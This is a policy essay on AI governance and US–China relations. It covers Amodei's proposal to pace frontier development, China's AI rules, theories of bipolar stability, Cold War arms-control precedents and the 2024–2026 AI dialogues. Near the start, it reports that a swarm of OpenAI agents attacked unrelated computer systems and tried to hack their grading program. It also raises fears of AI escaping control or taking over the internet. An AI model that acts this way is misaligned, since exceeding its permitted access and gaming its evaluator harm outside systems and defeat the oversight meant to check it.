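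This is real state oversight from an administration that dislikes regulation but accepts national security as a reason for it. Security officials want to know whether a model can break into a power grid and whether a rival could steal it, and the tests for this also help protect the public. Such oversight has two weaknesses as a safety rule. It focuses on release, although a model used only by its developer can still escape control or help build a more dangerous successor. It is also secretive. The Information reported in November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), that officials would not disclose how the framework works, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has stopped anything dangerous.

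On 29 September the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes it as an agreement by the developers to police themselves, and reports that two months later there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

### Amodei's plan

The accord followed an unusual appeal from the industry. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for slower progress. Within nine hours the four biggest American laboratories had endorsed the idea, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer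 systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turned the appeal into an outline for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its main elements:

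- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block training, internal use or release.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
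- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps by making companies wait before using a much stronger model to develop the next one.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The plan goes further than the early-access framework because it covers what companies do before release. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on future models, and it delayed training its next model from November to January. Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, each wait could shorten the American lead by two to three months, and the lead could be gone after about three generations of models. The actual loss would be smaller because American researchers would keep working during the wait, and Chinese developers who learn from American models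 would get new ones later.

Amodei would address this problem by slowing China as well, through export controls, tighter security and a crackdown on distillation. He opposes a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His position has changed since 2017, when, as Paul Triolo recalls in an essay for The Cairo Review, he warned that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". The two positions are compatible if a large enough lead leaves time for safety work, but then the plan depends on restrictions that may increase the hostility driving the race.

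David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would shape the rules to keep out smaller ones. He argues that testing and audits are fixed costs that a large laboratory can absorb but a business with many small custom models cannot. A law that applied only above a high threshold of compute or capability would answer much of this objection. But it would exempt smaller models that anyone can download and alter, and VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about those too.

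Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the company winning the race should not decide its speed. Anthropic was preparing to go public and had told investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. That financial interest is a good reason to distrust self-regulation, but Amodei distrusts it too and wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. The objection applies more strongly to who writes the details of the law. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, thinks governments should take the warning seriously without letting it entrench American companies or worsen the rivalry with Beijing.

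The companies behave partly as the race model predicts, since each wants a limit that also binds its competitors. But in the model, safety is only a handicap. Amodei says recruits have often chosen Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that rival companies became more interested in the practice when those recruits told them it was the reason. This is his account of his own company and is hard to check. If he is right, competition for staff and customers can improve safety as well as weaken it, though this incentive is probably too weak to justify giving up a decisive lead.

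Passing a law will be difficult even after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything Congress passes. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans may now be willing to cooperate on AI safety.

### China's rules and the *Qiushi* essay

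China regulated earlier. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for generative AI have made companies responsible for what their public services produce and for using lawful training data. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. The rules are binding, and a company that ignores them can lose its right to operate.

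China's AI rules also serve the Communist Party's control of information, so a strict rule on political content is no evidence that a model is safe in other respects. The 2023 measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public. A laboratory could therefore use a model to help train its successor without being subject to the measures. Chinese regulators have also weighed safety against growth. Their first draft of the measures required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, but the final version requires only effective steps to improve accuracy.

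On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). If those standards apply to training as well as public services, they could close the gap in the 2023 measures. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that worried Anthropic's researchers.

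Two weeks after the agency's announcement, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay under the name Qing Yuan on the difficulties of governing AI worldwide. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals humans do not expect and might even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The journal's website repeated the warning in a shorter extract on 27 November, so the editors evidently stood by it.

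The passage is only a small part of the essay, which also covers forged recordings of politicians, attacks on water and electricity systems, and the lack of computing power in poor countries. It blames unnamed countries' export controls and exclusive clubs for distrust that has held up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. Jacquesthibs notes that some readers take the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slower development. The key phrase is also ambiguous, since some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The essay is good evidence that a Party theorist can now discuss loss of control openly, but much weaker evidence that Beijing would accept a slower pace to prevent it.

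### The same race?

If China has a different goal from the American laboratories, the argument that safety rules would hand it victory is much weaker. Beijing's emphasis on deployment suggests that its goal is different, but Chinese companies may be more ambitious than their government. Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". From such statements, jacquesthibs concludes that Chinese companies increasingly believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence. This is an impression based on company leaders' public statements, which may exaggerate their companies' ambitions to attract investors.

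The difference in goals may give less protection than it seems to. A company that wants a cheaper and better model for Chinese factories has a good reason to automate its own research, which is the step Amodei wants the law to slow down. Chinese developers could therefore run many of the same risks without deciding to race for superintelligence. American companies would still be wrong to cite a Chinese race for superintelligence as a reason to avoid rules, because there is little evidence of one. They could more reasonably argue that American rules alone cannot prevent a Chinese laboratory from losing control of its own model.

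## Is a world of two powers more stable?

Allies are probably less likely to drag the dominant powers into a general war when there are two such powers than when there are five or six. In other ways a two-power world may be more dangerous. Each power has one obvious enemy and finds it harder to accept a deal that helps the other, and their rivalry can devastate other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union did agree on a hotline, a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and limits on their own missiles. But governments owned those weapons and could roughly count them, which is not true of AI.

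### Fewer rivals to misjudge

Kenneth Waltz made the classic case that a world of two powers is more stable in a 1964 article, "The Stability of a Bipolar World", and developed it in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). When there are two great powers, each knows that the other is its main danger and watches it closely. When there are five, a government may be unsure which of the others threatens it most, or may leave a common threat to others, as several governments did with Nazi Germany in the 1930s.

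Two such powers also depend little on their allies. In 1914 Germany felt that it could not do without Austria-Hungary, so it promised support against Serbia, and a regional quarrel became a world war. When Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956 to regain control of the Suez Canal, the United States was able to force them to withdraw because its own security did not depend on them. A superpower keeps up with its rival mainly by building its own economy and forces, which Kupchan considers more predictable and transparent than collecting allies. He contrasts this with Germany's decision in 1890 to let a secret treaty with Russia lapse, which began the realignment that produced the two alliances of 1914.

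Toft (2025) restates the argument for today in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*. Toft argues that a coalition's strength is hard to judge because its members may not fight, whereas two self-reliant powers can estimate the balance of power between them more accurately and learn each other's red lines.

Waltz accepted that two powers would often overreact, treating a change of government in a distant country as a defeat. He thought this a lesser evil than miscalculation, since overreaction wastes money and leads to limited wars, but miscalculation can lead to a general war. Even a limited war can be very deadly, though, as in Vietnam, where well over a million people were killed.

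The benefits of a two-power world may also take time to arrive. Kupchan sees a danger in its early years, when leaders may not yet recognise their position, but he thought Washington and Beijing had recognised it by 2022. Toft expects a change in the number of great powers to unsettle alliances, borders and governments for roughly a decade. He dates the present change to the late 2010s, so on his account the disruption would last until the late 2020s.

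### More partners and divided attention

In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, Deutsch and Singer (1964) expected war to become less common as the number of great powers grew. They defined stability as the probability that no state comes to dominate, most states survive and no large-scale war breaks out. Part of their argument is that more powers form more relationships. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among *n* powers, so two powers have one relationship and five have ten. With more relationships, a state's opponent on one issue is more likely to be its partner on another, and more outsiders can mediate.

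They also argued that each power has limited attention. A power with one rival can give it full attention, while a power that divides its attention equally among four rivals gives each a quarter. Less attention to any one rival should weaken the cycle in which each side arms in response to the other. Waltz drew the opposite conclusion, that a government with four rivals to follow will make more mistakes about each.

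Spreading a threat among more powers does not by itself slow an arms race. Suppose every state answers each $100 of new weapons aimed at it with $120 of its own. With two powers, an extra $100 by one leads to $120 by the other, then $144, and so on. With five powers, each of the other four might regard a quarter of the new weapons as aimed at itself and spend $30 in reply, which again totals $120. Spreading the threat can slow the race if governments ignore small threats, and Deutsch and Singer do assume that a conflict needs some minimum share of a government's attention before it escalates.

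In their model, a world of several powers also destroys itself eventually, but more slowly than a world of two tight blocs. They hoped that moving from two blocs to several powers would allow time to find a more dependable basis for order.

Wayman argues in *Bipolarity and War* that the two sides were partly talking about different things. Waltz's argument concerns how much power the top two states hold, while the argument about partners and mediators concerns how tightly states cluster into blocs. Wayman measured both among the major powers from 1815 to 1965, mostly at five-year intervals, and found almost no correlation between them (0.01).

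He counted a period as bipolar in power if the top two states held more than half of the major powers' combined capabilities. In the other periods, wars were about as frequent but much larger. These periods made up 34% of the total and saw 27% of the wars. Three-quarters of the wars that began when power was spread out were of high magnitude, including both world wars, compared with a quarter of those that began when it was concentrated. When alliance blocs loosened, less war tended to follow in the twentieth century, as Deutsch and Singer would expect, but more tended to follow in the nineteenth.

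On this evidence, the safest combination would be two strong powers without two rigid blocs, but the evidence is fairly weak. About two-thirds of the period counts as bipolar by Wayman's measure, whereas Waltz thought bipolarity began only after 1945. Nuclear weapons arrived at the same time, so we cannot tell whether they or bipolarity kept the long peace between Washington and Moscow.

### Two near-equals, one of them declining

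Copeland warns that a declining state may attack an equal if there are only two great powers. Part of his reasoning is that no bystander would be strong enough to profit from the war. In a world of several powers, even the winner may be ruined, because the fighting exhausts it and leaves the bystanders stronger.

His cases are Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs in the sixteenth century, all of which ended in major war. Wayman uses the war between Sparta and Athens to support the opposite conclusion. He classifies Greece as multipolar because both cities relied on coalitions. Athens felt compelled to defend Corcyra's navy, and Sparta could not let its ally Corinth lose. Specialists disagree about whether the same war was bipolar or multipolar, so the number of great powers in the distant past is a poor basis for confident claims about the future.

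All three of Copeland's cases also predate nuclear weapons. He argues that fear of decline contributed to the crises over Berlin and Cuba too, but neither became a war. However, Toft reports Øystein Tunsjø's finding that China has come much closer to the United States in capability than the Soviet Union ever did. If Copeland is right, this smaller gap makes the US–China relationship more dangerous whenever either government expects a steep decline, including one caused by the other's progress in AI.

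### Why a good deal can fail

Two rivals may refuse to cooperate even when both would benefit. In the 1980s many scholars thought the main obstacle was cheating, which international institutions could reduce by monitoring compliance. But Joseph Grieco argued in "Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation" (1988) that a state may reject a deal it fully expects the other side to honour, because the other side would gain more and might later use that advantage against it. Scholars call this a concern for relative gains.

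Suppose a deal is worth 3 to state A and 2 to state B. Let each state value the deal at

its own gain − r × the other state's gain,

where r runs from 0, for a state that cares only about its own gain, to 1, for a state that cares only about the gap. At r = 0.8, the deal is worth 3 − 1.6 = 1.4 to A and 2 − 2.4 = −0.4 to B. State B turns down a gain of 2 because A would get 3. It refuses whenever r is above two-thirds.

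A side payment can make the deal acceptable to both states. At r = 0.8, both accept if A transfers between about 0.22 and 0.78 to the other state. Side payments fail only at r = 1, where every possible division leaves one state unwilling or both indifferent. Concern for relative gains may therefore change the terms of a deal without preventing it, provided the two states can measure what each will gain. The United States, for example, caps H200 shipments to China at half of what American customers have received. Predicting which state would gain more from a shared method of controlling AI agents is much harder.

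Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that the problem shrinks quickly as the number of states grows. If only A and B take part in the deal, and B compares its gain with the average gain of all the other states, A's gain of 3 raises that average less when more outsiders gain nothing.

| Number of states | Value of the deal to B at r = 0.8 | Value of the deal to B at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
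| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 1.67 |

A third state is enough to change B's answer. By accepting the deal, B falls behind A but pulls ahead of the third state, and if B refuses, A may make the deal with the third state instead.

Relative gains can matter even in a world of nearly 200 states, because governments do not weigh all the others equally. If B gives A's gains 80% of the weight and everyone else's 20%, the deal is worth 2 − (0.8 × 3) = −0.4 to B even at r = 1 with many outsiders, so B refuses. Deals are therefore hardest in a world where two states are far more powerful than the rest.

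Robert Powell, in another 1991 article, asked why a state should care about the gap. The states in his model want only their own gains, but a rival that has gained more may be able to attack successfully. If war would do little enough damage to be a real option, this fear blocks cooperation. If war would be too destructive for anyone to choose, the same states can cooperate, even though no authority above them enforces the deal.

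Powell's account best explains why two rivals might trade freely in some goods and refuse to trade in others. Nuclear weapons would make war extremely destructive, so neither Washington nor Beijing has much reason to fear the other's profits from soybeans. AI is different if either government believes the technology could one day overcome nuclear deterrence. The two would then worry most about relative gains in AI, the field where they most need an agreement.

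### What parity contributed in the Cold War

The stability of the two-power Cold War mostly protected the superpowers themselves. They avoided a declared war with each other, although they came close in the crises over Berlin and Cuba, and Soviet pilots secretly fought Americans over Korea. They also armed or fought alongside opposing sides in Korea, Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan.

The United States and the Soviet Union also made agreements. The table lists four of them with the approximate ratio of American to Soviet nuclear warheads, based on estimates by the arms researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen.

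| Agreement | American warheads per Soviet warhead | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | 7 | Linked the two capitals directly by teleprinter |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | 3 | Barred most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and SALT I, 1972 | Just under 2 | Limited missile defences and froze the number of long-range missile launchers |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | 0.6 | Abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |

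The United States and the Soviet Union did not need parity to agree on the hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an important message from the Soviet leader took many hours to reach the American president, and both governments could see the danger of such a delay. The NPT did not require equal arsenals either, but Hatz reports an argument by Benjamin Boudreaux and others that it became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both found it in their interest to keep nuclear weapons from spreading.

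American and Soviet limits on their own forces depended more on parity. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. By Boudreaux's account, Moscow rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In 1964 Washington proposed a freeze on long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, and Moscow refused because it was far behind. By 1972 it had caught up enough to accept a freeze.

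Even then, parity was a judgement that did not require equal numbers. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based long-range missiles and the United States 1,054. The Americans accepted this because they had more warheads and bombers. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides later added thousands. The Soviet economy remained less than half the size of the American one, so the two countries needed rough equality only in the weapons under discussion, not in overall power.

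Parity did not end the rivalry. The superpowers backed opposite sides in Angola after signing the 1972 agreements, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. The political scientist Glenn Snyder had argued in 1965 that if both sides are sure neither will risk a nuclear war, each may feel safer starting a smaller conflict. Scholars now call this the stability–instability paradox.

### How the United States and China differ

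The United States and China traded about $580 billion of goods in 2024, whereas American trade with the Soviet Union never exceeded a few billion dollars a year. Kupchan calls the US–China relationship a "Cold Peace" and expects the two countries to compete mainly over trade, finance and technology, which is less dangerous than military competition. This is less reassuring now than when he wrote, because both governments have restricted supplies of chips and rare earths to put pressure on each other, and China has continued to expand its nuclear arsenal, which Kupchan put at roughly 350 warheads, compared with 3,750 for the United States.

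Geography may matter more. The main Cold War front ran across the middle of Europe, where a Soviet advance could have decided who controlled the continent. Any fighting there threatened to become a nuclear war, which made both sides careful. Tunsjø points out that the United States and China face each other mostly across water. The sea makes it hard for either to invade the other, so he expects a less intense arms race than in the Cold War. But a clash over ships or small islands need not threaten either country's survival, so leaders may believe they can fight one and keep it limited. Tunsjø concludes that a limited war is more likely in maritime East Asia than it was in Cold War Europe.

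Kupchan thinks a war over Taiwan is unlikely because nuclear weapons deter both sides and because each country's intelligence services can concentrate on the other, which makes a surprise attack harder. His argument is more reassuring about a planned invasion than about a collision between warships that neither government intended, which is the kind of conflict that worries Tunsjø.

Another difference from the Cold War is that AI is privately owned, whereas governments owned the warheads and could promise to limit them. One group of researchers expects AI to give companies, and even some wealthy individuals, more political influence, as the internet did. They think one country might monopolise a breakthrough weapon, but that this is unlikely in the near term because advanced technology spreads so quickly. If power spreads too, the world could have two dominant states but several organisations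 able to start a dangerous AI project. Waltz's argument that two governments can watch each other and restrain their followers would then apply less well.

AI capability is also hard to measure. Satellites could photograph missile silos, each of which held one missile, but a photograph of a data centre does not show how capable its models are. This undermines Waltz's central claim, because a government can concentrate entirely on one rival and still misjudge it badly.

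### Which lessons carry over

Hatz argues that nuclear history can be useful to AI policy even where the two technologies differ. It provides concepts such as deterrence and examples of failed approaches, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It is a much less reliable source of institutions to copy. Many of the works she reviews express doubt that an AI agency could imitate the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear materials, because software is harder to track than those materials and changes faster than institutions do.

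The lesson of the hotline applies best to AI, because two powers can use a direct line even if they are unequal in strength or disagree about how to measure it. An AI hotline would have to work differently, though, since a company might discover that its system was attacking foreign computers before its government did.

The NPT is a weaker precedent. Washington and Beijing both have an interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists, much as the superpowers wanted to limit the number of nuclear states. But making a bomb requires uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can monitor, whereas anyone can copy a model once its developer has published its weights. Hatz notes that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel. Boudreaux and others add that the major powers lack a shared idea of what stability in AI would mean.

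In the Cold War, each superpower became vulnerable because its rival built more weapons, whereas an AI accident in either the United States or China could harm both, whoever is ahead. The two countries could therefore share an interest in preventing accidents before they reach parity. Sharing the means of prevention is harder, because Ding finds from the history of nuclear safety that complex safety technologies can't be shared without close technical cooperation and a good deal of trust. Explaining them can expose sensitive information about the systems they protect.

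For now, numerical limits are the part of nuclear arms control that transfers least well to AI. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so Beijing would see a freeze on compute much as Moscow saw the 1964 proposal. A limit on model capability would seem fairer to China, whose models are only months behind, but it would be harder to check and would offer Washington little in return for giving up its advantage in chips.

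Nuclear history is also a reason not to leave safety work until the last moment. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its exceptional secrecy. Ord concludes that a leading AI project could not count on a long lead over its rivals in which to make its system safe.

Governments may also have only a short time in which to make bold agreements. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, also in Hatz's review, find that governments seriously considered radical plans for international control of nuclear technology between 1944 and 1951, partly because the atomic bomb had shocked them. No AI event has caused a comparable shock. The Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline within eight months, but Washington and Moscow already agreed on what had nearly happened. After an AI accident, the US and China might disagree about whether the system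 had malfunctioned or its owner had ordered an attack.

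## What have Washington and Beijing agreed about AI?

Washington and Beijing have agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In 2024 they declared that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. An American official says that the two countries' leaders agreed in November 2026 that humans must take part in all major military decisions. None of these commitments is legally binding or limits what companies in either country may build.

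### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start a government dialogue on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023. The two governments held one round of talks, their first official ones on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China's team included political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted from AI risks to politics and trade. In separate statements afterwards, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

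The subject of the talks is slightly unclear, since Brookings describes a meeting about military uses of AI and Fudan University describes one about AI risks and global governance. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

The two governments did support each other's non-binding resolutions on AI at the United Nations General Assembly that year. In March, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI.

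On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for prudence in developing military AI. The nuclear commitment is still the firmest statement the two countries have made about AI, because it concerns one specific decision and both governments included it in their official accounts. It probably required little change from either, since neither was known to be planning to let a computer launch its missiles. They also did not define human control. A president who had five minutes to approve a launch based on an AI system's warning would formally be in control, but might have no real chance to check the warning.

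### The dialogue resumes

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency, so its reports are a good guide to what Beijing wants on record.

The talks took four months to arrange. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported in July that officials would discuss the risks of frontier models and tensions over AI competition. According to Asia Times, some Chinese commentators thought the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

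*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue, though it was the first only under Trump. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington and focused on creating a channel for AI incidents.

### Two versions of the September agreement

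After Xi's visit from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own list of results. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American list's main passage on AI. The Chinese list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), puts AI seventh.

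| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No agreement on a name |

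The two lists are so similar that officials must have negotiated the wording together. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said that both sides had agreed on "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". After the November meeting, Xinhua used "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's remarks and "super intelligence" for Trump's. Beijing seems willing to let Trump use his term but not to adopt it itself.

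The two texts appear to have the same scope, given how loosely the Trump administration uses its term. But the difference in wording could matter if a government wanted to avoid reporting an accident, because it could use the stricter meaning to claim that the system involved was not superintelligent. A shared definition would prevent this, whichever name the two countries chose.

The Chinese list also mentions a planned memorandum between the two armed forces on crisis communication and prevention, to be concluded "as soon as possible". Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the summit as producing no major breakthroughs. It quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on military contacts and working-level talks as an attempt to make stable relations depend less on the two leaders.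 The memorandum is not specifically about AI, but it could be the more useful agreement if, for example, an autonomous American drone hit a Chinese ship.

### An incident channel without instructions

Neither government has defined an AI incident. Stan (2026), in *'Always under human control'*, reports that the United States proposed an alert system before the summit for incidents that threaten national security, while the Chinese account of the leaders' talks put more emphasis on preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI. These ideas overlap, but some important cases might fall under only one. Nobody had misused OpenAI's agents when they attacked outside computer systems earlier in the year. Fraud using faked voices is clearly misuse, but it rarely threatens national security.

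Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear how much each side would have to tell the other. A useful warning about a runaway AI agent might need to include which systems the agent had entered and how to recognise it. But that information could reveal weaknesses in an American company's model or in a Chinese power grid. A government might therefore send a warning too vague to act on, or wait until it had removed the sensitive details.

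It is also unclear who will staff the channel. Bessent led the American side in setting it up, but a finance ministry is an odd place to receive an urgent warning about software. The Geneva talks showed the problem with one government sending technical experts and the other sending diplomats. In an emergency, the official who answers would need to understand the warning and reach someone with the authority to act on it.

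China and the United States have had trouble with crisis lines before. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The telephone link worked, but Beijing refused the call. Chinese officials have often withheld military contact when they were angry with Washington, which is when such contact is most useful.

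Nothing published so far requires the recipient of an alert to reply, or the sender to shut down the system that caused it. The Cold War hotline also began without clear duties. The 1963 memorandum described the equipment in detail but didn't specify when either government had to use it. In 1971, Washington and Moscow finally promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war. They also promised to do everything they could to make the weapon harmless. A channel without clear duties can therefore be a first step, although the superpowers took eight years to add those duties.

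### What happened in Shenzhen

Bessent raised expectations before Trump's November visit to Shenzhen. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to share good methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would have been real progress beyond exchanging general views. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, and six days later Washington tightened its rules on Chinese access to chips abroad.

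Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It is unclear whether the dialogue's planned November exchange took place. The leaders talked about AI, and the two governments might count that as the exchange. But the work Bessent had described requires people who know how to test a model, so a conversation between presidents would not accomplish it.

The most important claim about the meeting comes from Bessent alone. He told the American television channel CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports two other versions from the same interview. In one, SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". In the other, no major military operation should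 begin without human involvement.

The first version covers far more than the other two. For decades, warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor might react too slowly. A rule about "any" military decision would forbid this automatic fire, but a rule about major operations would not. The leaders more likely meant the narrower rule, but it lets each government decide which operations are major. "Involved" is also a weak word. An officer who approves a list of a hundred targets in a minute is involved in the decision, even if AI chose all of them.

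China's public account neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. This is consistent with a rule about military decisions, but it is a general aim, and Xinhua reports it as Xi's proposal, not as an agreement. Governments often leave things out of such accounts, but Beijing published the nuclear statement in 2024, so its silence on a much broader military promise is a reason for caution. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the rule would work.

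The evidence for the reported agreement on "minimum guardrails" is weaker. The phrase comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC on the day of the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said he and Xi both saw value in at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Xinhua's account contains nothing similar. The "agreement" is therefore Trump's description of a shared attitude and commits neither government to any particular safeguard.

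### "Constructive strategic stability"

Since May, both governments have described their goal as a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In nuclear theory, strategic stability means that neither side could gain by striking first, even in a crisis. Trump and Xi use the phrase much more loosely, for a relationship in which the two countries compete while keeping their disputes under control. Their usage doesn't imply any particular number of weapons or any limit on AI.

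The two governments also emphasise different things. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (May 2026) gives "fairness and reciprocity" as the basis of the relationship. For Trump this largely means trade. In Shenzhen he praised a new trade body for bringing better balance to a very unbalanced relationship. Bessent spoke of "balance and reciprocity" and said the United States wanted to reduce its dependence on China without cutting economic ties.

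By September, the Chinese version had become "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) presents the longer phrase as one both leaders accepted. Adding "respect" probably matters to Beijing, because Chinese diplomats have long used the word to mean that Washington should accept the Communist Party's rule and stay out of what China considers its own affairs, above all Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States should "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks in the relationship.

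*Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers a more tactical explanation, in which Xi wants to extend the trade truce and gain time, hold off new tariffs and export controls, and encourage Washington to put pressure on Taiwan. Fudan University, in Shanghai, is more hopeful and says the new framework gives AI a more practical place in talks between the two governments. These explanations are compatible, because a country that wants time to build its own chip industry also has good reason to avoid a crisis, and talks about AI let it show goodwill without giving up much.

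In November the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, according to Xinhua. If the plan covers AI, it could make the slogan more specific. So far, the slogan has been vague enough for both leaders to accept without settling their disagreements.

### Why neither leader wants to slow down

Xi arrived in Washington less than two weeks after the heads of the leading American AI companies had backed slower development. The two presidents had an unusual opportunity, since the companies with the most to lose from a slowdown were asking for one, but neither took it up.

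Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he said he would not allow strong regulations meant to control or suppress SI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue with other countries must not "drift toward global governance". The administration can therefore accept a hotline much more easily than a shared limit on development, because a hotline leaves American companies free to build what they like.

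Xi has sounded more supportive of AI safety than Trump. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that in Washington Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described a similar contrast in November. But in his published remarks at these meetings, Xi called for cooperation and human control, not for slower progress. In May, Guo spoke of promoting AI's development as well as improving its governance.

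Beijing has not explained why it doesn't favour a slowdown, but two reasons are likely. A slowdown now would preserve the American lead, and Amodei's plan would also tighten export controls on China, so Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that they were being asked to help the United States stay ahead. AI is also central to their plans for economic growth as China's population ages.

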